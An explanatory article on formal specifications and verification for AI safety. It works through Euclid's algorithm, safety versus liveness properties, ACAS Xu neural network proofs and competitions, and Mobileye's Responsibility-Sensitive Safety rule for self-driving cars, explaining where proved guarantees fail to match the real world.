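# Formal specification of AI safety requirements and the guarantees derived from it

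## What a formal specification is and how a guarantee follows from it

A formal specification is a mathematical or logical statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. "The car should drive safely" is not a formal specification, because two honest people can watch the same journey and disagree about whether the car complied. "The car never comes within two metres of another vehicle" is closer, because every journey either complies or does not once the specification defines how to measure the distance. Formal verification means proving that a system complies with its specification, usually with a computer to search for the proof or check it. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes.

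Researchers have wanted such guarantees for artificial intelligence for some time. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes verification as a way to gain high confidence that a system will satisfy "a set of formal constraints", and calls it desirable wherever safety is critical, as in self-driving cars. It cites as a success seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program through which all others reach the hardware). Engineers checked seL4 mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Proofs are attractive for AI because they can cover situations that nobody thought to test.

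### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee, in the sense used here, is a statement about behaviour that somebody has proved. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list what goes into the proof: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ, which is the specification. A verifier, the program that does the checking, takes all three and returns yes or no. With a "no" it typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the specification. The result, when the answer is yes, has the form

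$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

which reads "S, running in E, satisfies Φ". The environment model is the mathematical description of the world that the proof assumes. For a device driver it might describe the operating system, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out, and the purpose of writing it down is to make the assumptions explicit. In the AI case S might be a whole self-driving car, with a trained vision network as one of its parts.

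The formula can also be read as a set of runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set. A guarantee then means that every run the system can produce in the modelled environment is in the set the specification allows.

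A small example from Lamport's textbook *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) shows how a guarantee is derived. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive whole numbers M and N. It starts with x = M and y = N. If x and y are equal, it stops; otherwise it replaces the larger with the difference between them and repeats. Starting from 12 and 16, it goes to 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4, so the GCD is 4. The specification requires that the program eventually stops and that x and y then both equal GCD(M, N).

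The proof relies on a fact that stays true throughout the run, which Lamport calls an invariant. Here the invariant is GCD(x, y) = GCD(M, N). It holds at the start, when x is M and y is N. Each subtraction preserves it, because any number that divides both x and y also divides x − y, and any number that divides both x − y and y also divides x, so the two pairs have the same common divisors. The program stops only when x = y, and the GCD of a number with itself is that number, so the final value is GCD(M, N). The program must stop because x + y is a positive whole number that gets smaller with every subtraction, which cannot continue forever.

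Those few lines cover all of the infinitely many pairs of positive whole numbers. They also rest on the easily missed assumption that the operating system cannot change x and y at will while the algorithm runs. If it can, Lamport remarks, the algorithm will not give the right answer.

### Where a guarantee can fail

If another program overwrites x, Euclid's algorithm may return a wrong result even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes that no other program does this. So a guarantee can fail because the model does not match the world, because the specification does not match what people wanted, or because the proof or the program that checked it is wrong. Computer scientists use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right but that the proof does not itself establish.

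The mismatch between model and world is a large problem for AI. Even in conventional engineering, people usually write the environment model by hand, and *Sciduction* (2012) warns that verifiers miss bugs when the model is incorrect. The usual remedy is to let the modelled environment do more than the real one can, so that the proof still covers reality. Seshia and colleagues explain why this does not carry over to AI. It works in the classic successes, such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. A car in rush-hour city traffic has no such boundary, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. Such a permissive model of the other road users would also include so many absurd manoeuvres that the verifier would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) likewise concedes that in some settings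 a faithful and sufficiently precise environment model may be "difficult or even impossible" to provide.

Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying the assumptions a system relies on and having the system monitor them as it runs, so that a broken assumption at least raises an alarm. This helps with assumptions that sensors can check. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposes verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling the real environment. Such a proof may well be feasible, but the system's knowledge can still differ from the real environment. For example, a car that brakes correctly for every pedestrian it detects can still hit one it fails to detect.

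The mismatch between specification and intention is different because no proof can remove it. Lamport says of his own method that whether a specification means what people want it to mean cannot be a formal question, since their desires have no formal definition. Anyone trying to prove that a specification matched an intention would first have to write the intention in logic, which would be another specification. In practice, according to *Sciduction*, specifications are "rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent", and the decision to stop verifying often depends on whether the engineers have written enough properties and the right ones.

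Machine learning makes formal specification harder. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a module in a car that tells humans from other objects, which is hard to specify because nobody has a formula for what a human looks like to a camera. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. That requirement is easy to formalise, but it may not be what people want, as discussed below.

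Mistakes in the proof are the easiest of these problems to address. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguishes informal proofs, which aim to convince an intelligent and sceptical human, from formal ones, which are detailed enough for a computer to check. He came to favour formal proofs because, as he reports in the later book, proofs in the ordinary mathematical style became unreliable as his algorithms grew. He also notes there that an earlier reference work gives a wrong definition for one operator of his own logic. A checking program catches such mistakes, though it can have bugs too. Engineers who distrust it can run a second checker, written by other people, on the same proof, but this does not help them if their model of city traffic is wrong.

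### Safety properties and liveness properties

Specifications are built from two kinds of requirement, which Lamport named in the 1977 paper. A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually does. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives an example of each for a group of AI agents that invests a user's money. The safety property is that the agent that makes the transactions must not invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. The liveness property is that every request from the user must eventually get a response. The paper states 30 such requirements in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually".

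Alpern and Schneider turned the intuition into definitions. Let σ be a complete, infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning of a run, and β any infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

In words: if a run violates P, there is a moment by which the damage has occurred, and no continuation can repair it. P is a liveness property if

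$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P$$

so that whatever has happened so far, things could still turn out well. The practical consequence concerns evidence. A log file can show that the agent invested too early. No log file can show that a response will never come, because it might come tomorrow.

The technical meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. The requirement that a car eventually stop after the driver presses the brake is a liveness property, even though it matters for everyday safety. If the car must stop within four seconds, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline will be visible in the log. Lamport notes that for many real-time systems, such deadlines are all that anyone cares about.

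Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all runs except those in P̄ but outside P. Then L is a liveness property, and the runs in both P̄ and L are exactly the runs in P. The specification of Euclid's algorithm splits into the safety property "if it stops, the answer is right" and the liveness property "it stops".

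### What proof, probability and testing cover

Lamport calls a program correct if every possible run satisfies the required properties, and admits that this may look unreasonably strict. He writes that he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99 per cent of the time. Extensive testing can achieve that for many programs.

Tests directly show only that the system behaved acceptably in the runs somebody tried, but statistics can extend the result to other runs. Suppose 30,000 independent test runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000 or higher, the probability of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent (0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is just under 0.05), so there is fair ground to believe the rate is lower. This probabilistic bound covers untried runs only if they come from the same source as the tests. That condition can easily fail for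 an AI system in public use. Seshia and colleagues cite work in which alterations to an input, too small for a human to notice, made a trained classifier give the wrong answer, and an attacker who looks for such alterations is not drawing inputs at random.

A proof covers every run that is possible in the modelled environment, so it does not rely on future conditions resembling those tested. Its guarantee applies to the real world only if the world resembles the model. A specification can also be probabilistic. If the model assigns probabilities to what other drivers do, the specification can require the chance of a collision to be below one in a million, and the proof then establishes that bound for the modelled drivers.

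Model checking lies between testing and proof. A program examines every possible run of a small version of the system, say with three processes where the real one has hundreds. Lamport finds it very good at catching errors, and says that deciding whether the small version justifies confidence in the large one takes engineering judgement. No automatic verifier can decide for every program whether it meets a given requirement on its behaviour.

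### The solution set

Besides checking whether a given system satisfies a specification, we can ask which systems satisfy it. The set of all systems, policies or outputs that satisfy a specification is called its solution set (a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions).

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that no element of the output list is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order. So does a program that always returns 1, 1, 1. A verifier would be correct to approve both. For the input 3, 1, 2, the specification allows infinitely many outputs, including the intended one, 1, 2, 3. A specification is weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and researchers have measured how often this happens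 in programs that AI systems write.

Adding "and the output is a rearrangement of the input" fixes this. That condition alone allows six outputs for 3, 1, 2, but only 1, 2, 3 is also sorted. Any list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, because the smallest number has to come first, the smallest of the rest next, and so on. The specification is now strong for lists of numbers, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each valid input. If the list contains people sorted by age, the specification is weak again, because two people of the same age can appear in either order.

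Many programs can satisfy even a strong specification. Dozens of sorting algorithms produce the single output that a sorting specification permits for a given list, some quickly and some very slowly. A program that sorts the list and also sends a copy of it to a stranger satisfies the specification too, because the specification constrains only the output.

The sorting specification is also too weak if it is written as a pure safety property, "if the program stops, the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input". A program that runs forever without producing anything satisfies it. Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, and he recommends checking liveness partly to catch specifications that are easier to satisfy than intended. The requirement that a self-driving car keep its distance while moving has the same weakness, because a car that never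 moves satisfies it.

Each added requirement removes candidates or leaves the set as it was; it can never let a new one in. If Sol(Φ) is the solution set of Φ, then

$$\mathrm{Sol}(\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2) = \mathrm{Sol}(\Phi_1) \cap \mathrm{Sol}(\Phi_2)$$

Adding a requirement can rule out an unwanted solution, but continuing to add them may eventually rule out every solution. Suppose the sorting specification also required that no number appear twice in the output. The input 2, 2, 1 would then have no acceptable output, because a rearrangement has to keep both 2s. The specification would be unsatisfiable, meaning that no program could satisfy it on every list.

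One way out is to drop a requirement. Another is to narrow the valid inputs to lists without repeats, which adds an assumption about the environment. Unlike a new requirement, a new assumption can only enlarge the solution set, because the system has to behave well in fewer situations. This makes assumptions tempting. For example, an author might mean to restrict the program to non-empty lists of numbers above 0 and below 100, but write "below 0 and above 100" by mistake. No such list exists, so every program satisfies the specification "for every valid input, the output is a sorted rearrangement", since there is no valid input on which to fail. A specification or a proof that holds only because its conditions can never be met is vacuous. Vacuity is harder to notice than unsatisfiability, because the verifier reports success, whereas the builder of an unsatisfiable specification finds that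 nothing works.

Real models can go wrong in this way even without a misplaced sign. Lamport describes a timing model in which a process must take its next step within, say, two seconds but must also wait at least three. A run can obey both rules only if its clock never passes two seconds. If the model also includes the harmless-looking requirement that time goes on without limit, it allows no runs at all once a process must take that step, so any claim about "all runs" is true. Lamport advises checking that things which ought to be possible are possible. For example, a proof that two processes never use the printer at once should be followed by a check that a process can ever use it. An easy first proof is reason to be especially suspicious.

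When several systems satisfy a specification, proving that they do gives no reason to prefer one of them, but somebody still ends up running a particular one. A programmer who is asked to sort a list will use common sense and write a real sorting program, even if the specification allows other programs. An automatic search for the shortest program that passes the verifier will find one that always returns the empty list. The aircraft network, the driving rule and the AI agents in the cases ahead are very different systems, but for each of them we can ask what people specified, assumed and proved, and what determined the choice among the remaining solutions.

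## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to advise its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained a set of neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. These prototype networks became a standard test case for neural network verification after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of them.

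A table has a finite number of entries, so someone could check them all. A network gives an answer for every combination of inputs, including those between the table's entries. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every combination.

### The networks and two of their properties

There are 45 networks. The system chooses among them by the previous advisory (five possibilities) and by τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs:

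- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The network has 300 hidden units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive, and so outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, and so outputs zero.

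Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Each gives a range for the inputs and a condition that the scores must meet throughout that range. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The angles put the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, with the two aircraft on almost exactly opposite headings.

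Property 8 applies to the network for τ = 100 and a previous advisory of "weak left". The intruder is behind the ownship on its right and flies in nearly the same direction:

$$0 \le \rho \le 60760,\quad -\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi,\quad -0.1 \le \psi \le 0.1,\quad 600 \le v_{\text{own}}, v_{\text{int}} \le 1200$$

The lowest score must then belong to "clear of conflict" or "weak left", because anything more drastic is unnecessary with so much time remaining.

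Both are safety properties. Their environment model is minimal, consisting only of the input ranges, and does not represent aircraft motion.

### Bounding and splitting

To prove such a property, a verifier shows that no input in the range breaks it. It cannot try all the inputs, so it works out which values each unit can take. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the method:

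$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Suppose the property is that y is at most 1. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they neither prove nor refute the property, because they allow values of y above 1 that the network may never produce. For example, y cannot equal 2, because the first unit is 2 only when x = 2, and the second is 0 only when x is 1 or less. The bounds are loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on x.

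The only open question about the units is whether the second one is active, and that changes at x = 1. So the verifier splits the problem there:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is inactive and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together the two cases give a range of exactly 0 to 1, which proves the property. The second case needs algebra as well as the split, because interval bounds alone would give 0 to 2 there. The algebra is easy because a network of this type becomes a linear formula once the state of every unit is fixed.

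Proving a property is difficult because a network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex represents each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit only after five corrections to that unit have failed to resolve the inconsistency. It also tightens the bounds as it runs, which often shows that a unit can only be active, or only inactive, in the remaining cases. After splits on about 10 per cent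 of the units, the tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Property 3 took 52,080 splits across 42 networks.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours for the settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 109.6 |
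| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
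| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

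The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. This was a large advance in 2017. In a preliminary comparison on eight much simpler problems, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, an input at which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Another property, property 2, was violated by 35 networks, but on reflection the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. In this case the proof attempt found a mistake in the specification. Finding such mistakes is useful, but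 it means that somebody has to examine each counterexample and decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

Reluplex can also check robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs do not change the advisory. At one arbitrary input point, it found that changing each input by at most 0.05 could switch the advisory, and proved that changing each by at most 0.025 could not.

Verifiers have improved much since then. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, still includes these networks. It tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The solved problems include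 property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

### From the network to the aircraft

So for these networks the ten properties are now a solved problem. Whether the aircraft avoid each other is another matter.

Most of the properties cover only a small part of the input space. The ranges in property 3 make up about one part in 40 million of the volume of all inputs for which the system should work (distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200). Volume is a crude measure, since some situations are far more common than others, and property 7 covers the whole input range of the one network it applies to. But in most of the space, the ten properties don't constrain what most of the networks advise. A network that always output "strong right" would satisfy properties 3, 4 and 5. Property 6 would rule it out, but many other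 bad networks would remain. Training on the lookup table determines which of the networks that satisfy the properties is produced, and the proofs don't cover that training.

Another weakness of Property 3 is that it covers only encounters in which a turn comes too late to separate the aircraft. They approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other, the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The property is a sensible check that the network has learned something about head-on encounters, but proving it does not help keep these two aircraft apart.

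A proof that aircraft avoid collision requires an environment model that includes how they move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the full range of speeds and positions. This is called closed-loop verification, because the network's advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. The requirement that the aircraft never collide cannot be satisfied without some assumption about the intruder, since a faster intruder can deliberately hit the ownship. Bak and Tran therefore assumed an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also assumed perfect sensors and an ownship that obeys every advisory exactly and at once. A system that fails under these assumptions can hardly be considered safe in real flights, where conditions are worse.

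The method works backwards from the collision. It divides all the near-collision states (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell and each possible advisory, the laws of motion give the exact set of states one second earlier. The program runs the network on those earlier states, keeps the ones in which the network would have issued that advisory, and goes back another second. If eventually no states remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a route to a collision.

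There are infinitely many states, so the method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the network. It then only has to run the network at each grid point, without analyzing the network's layers. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs.

The attempted proof failed within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the resulting routes on the original networks, without rounding, they also led to near collisions. In one, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the angle θ jumped from −π to π, although the intruder had barely moved. All ten properties of Katz and colleagues concern single advisories,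 so none could have ruled out a bad sequence of advisories.

Simulation would have found some of these cases. Random encounters at equal altitude averaged about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulations, and those where the vertical separation was shrinking over time averaged 0.07. Even after 150 million simulations, the fastest ownship in any near collision of the second type flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

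Bak and Tran eventually obtained a proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. A thousand feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so the guarantee is of little use for a typical drone. It also applies only to the system with rounding. Relying on it would mean building the rounding into the aircraft, which is feasible and, as Bak and Tran suggest, might make certification easier.

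An earlier proof for a related system, Horizontal CAS, also covered the aircraft's movement. It used smaller networks, fixed the two speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, and took 227 hours of processor time. Its method could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, again with rounding, in about a minute. Proving safety for one pair of speeds is evidently much easier than proving it for all pairs.

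### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

The proofs in *Reluplex* treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each step. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so the statement "the sum is at most 0.3" is false on a computer even though it holds for real numbers. A network performs thousands of such rounded steps, and a verifier may perform millions.

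Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues stated that these precautions raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports a systematic search that found inputs that broke a verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. Jia and Rinard also showed how to construct networks that make a verifier return wrong results. They recommend modelling floating-point rounding accurately in both the network and the verifier, or at least leaving a sufficient margin for it. PyRAT, one of the three programs that solved all the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, is claimed to do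 this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The competition's organisers have had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the problem by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they recomputed the output using a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

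Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes with nothing to check. The competition's organisers therefore include problems with known answers, some with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. Across the main part of the competition, they counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers list no errors for Vibecheck, although that is weaker evidence than a proof that the program is correct. They hope eventually to require every "proved" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust most of the verifier.

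### Neural network verification in 2026

The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition. The networks ranged in size from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet16. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify if the property allows only one input pixel to change.

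Robustness is still the most common kind of property, usually requiring that no small change to an image's pixels alter its classification. Other problems require that a larger input produce a larger output, that predicted power flows respect the limits of a grid, or that a controller keep a simulated system within safe bounds. The controller problems build the laws of motion into the network under test, so the competition now includes closed-loop questions like those Bak and Tran asked, but on small systems with two to six state variables. A new version of the specification language can also describe several networks in one property, which allows direct comparisons between them.

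Guarantees for image classifiers remain partial even when engineers train the network to be easy to verify. One such network classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but the winning verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the answer was correct and would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The verifier settled 38 of the problems in a set of 60 chosen to include many hard ones of this kind.

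The competition includes small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Two of the transformers are image classifiers with two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, that aims at large GPT models, so this size limit may rise.

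Faster verification would not settle what to prove. safeNLP, the competition's only language benchmark, shows how much a formal property can currently cover. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked for a proof that the network puts every point in the box into the right class. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box. The language model is also unverified and belongs to the trusted base.

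For a language model, one could state the requirement that a small change to the numbers representing a prompt never makes a particular next word the most likely one. The requirement that a reply contain no harmful medical advice cannot yet be stated this way, because nobody has defined the set of harmful replies as conditions on numbers. A second network could classify the replies, but the guarantee would then be about that network's classifications, which can be wrong. A reply also comes from hundreds of runs of the model, each of which depends on the words before it, so proofs about single runs would leave the same gap as proofs about single advisories did for the aircraft.

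## A formula for safe distance between self-driving cars

Bak and Tran's aircraft proof assumed an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Cars on a road brake, swerve and change lanes, so Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, instead assume limits on how hard other cars brake and accelerate. From these limits they derive a driving rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is meant to guarantee that a car that follows it never causes an accident. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems.

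"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because testing would take too long. It estimates that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and that society will probably accept self-driving cars only at about one per billion. Confirming that rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again, because other drivers react to what the car does.

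### The minimum following distance

Suppose two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. RSS assumes that

- the front car brakes at most at b_max
- the rear car takes a response time ρ (a time here, not a distance), during which it accelerates at most at a
- the rear car then brakes at least at b_min until it stops.

A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). In the worst case the front car brakes at b_max and covers v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car covers v_rρ + ½aρ² during the response time, reaches the speed v_r + aρ, and then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The minimum safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

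$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

Comparing stopping distances is not enough, because the cars must also not touch before they stop. The proof therefore requires b_min to be no larger than b_max, so that the front car slows at least as quickly as the rear one. Once the rear car is faster, it then stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Without the condition on b_min and b_max, the formula can fail. A car at 40 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² both need 100 metres to stop. With an instant response, the formula would give a safe distance of zero for the faster car following the slower one.

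Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31 metres during the response time and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs another 128 metres to stop, for a total of 159 metres. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe gap is 102.75 metres. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls from 128 to 64 metres, and the safe gap shrinks to 38.75 metres.

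*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following this RSS rule in one lane do not collide. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and compares the code's behaviour with that of simulated cars.

### From proper responses to no collisions

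The distance formula covers a single emergency, and an induction extends it to a whole journey, much like the invariant argument for Euclid's algorithm. The cars start at a safe distance, and while the distance stays safe, the rear car may drive freely. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS, which is to accelerate at most at a during the response time, then brake at least at b_min until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Immediately before the distance became unsafe, the gap was large enough for the rear car to stop in time under these limits, so the cars do not collide. Once the distance is safe again, the same argument applies to the next emergency.

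RSS calculates a safe lateral distance in the same way, assuming that both cars may accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and one that closes in from behind must brake.

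On an ordinary multi-lane road, a car can work out its response to each other vehicle separately. Each response limits the car's own acceleration along or across the lane, so the car can obey all the limits by obeying the strictest. It also has to check only its next command, rather than everything that might happen in the next ten minutes, because an emergency response will still be available afterwards. Junctions need additional rules about priority. For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is room to do so.

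Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if all road users respond properly, there will be no collisions. The guarantee is much weaker for one compliant car among ordinary drivers. RSS defines a road user as responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly, so by definition a compliant car is never responsible. The theorem gives this definition some substance because it implies that somebody must have broken the rule before any collision. But a compliant car can still be in a collision. In the middle lane of a full motorway, it cannot escape if a car beside it suddenly steers into it, and the only way to rule this out would be to keep it off the road.

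RSS also requires that if another driver misbehaves, the car must avoid the crash if it can do so without breaking its own constraints. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of veering into the next lane to avoid an object, even across a lane marking. The rule makes crashes less likely, but it does not guarantee that the car will have a way to escape.

Intel's public claim went further than the definition. According to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017), a car in a "Safe State" cannot be the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles do. But if a car brakes at b_max for a plastic bag and a tailgater hits it, the front car's braking is one of the causes of the accident, even though the front car is not responsible under RSS.

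### Getting somewhere

A parked car satisfies RSS, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require a safety model to be useful, meaning that a car can follow it and still drive normally.

This requirement determines which dangers RSS lets a car ignore. For example, a car leaving a side street cannot see what is behind the building on the corner. If it had to allow for a hidden car at any speed, it could never pull out, so RSS lets it assume that hidden cars keep to a speed limit. There could also be a stopped car hidden in front of the vehicle ahead. To allow for that at 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to keep a gap of at least 45 metres. Motorway drivers often keep a much smaller gap, so RSS lets the car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance too. These assumptions make the rule more practical, but it may fail on real roads when one of them is false.

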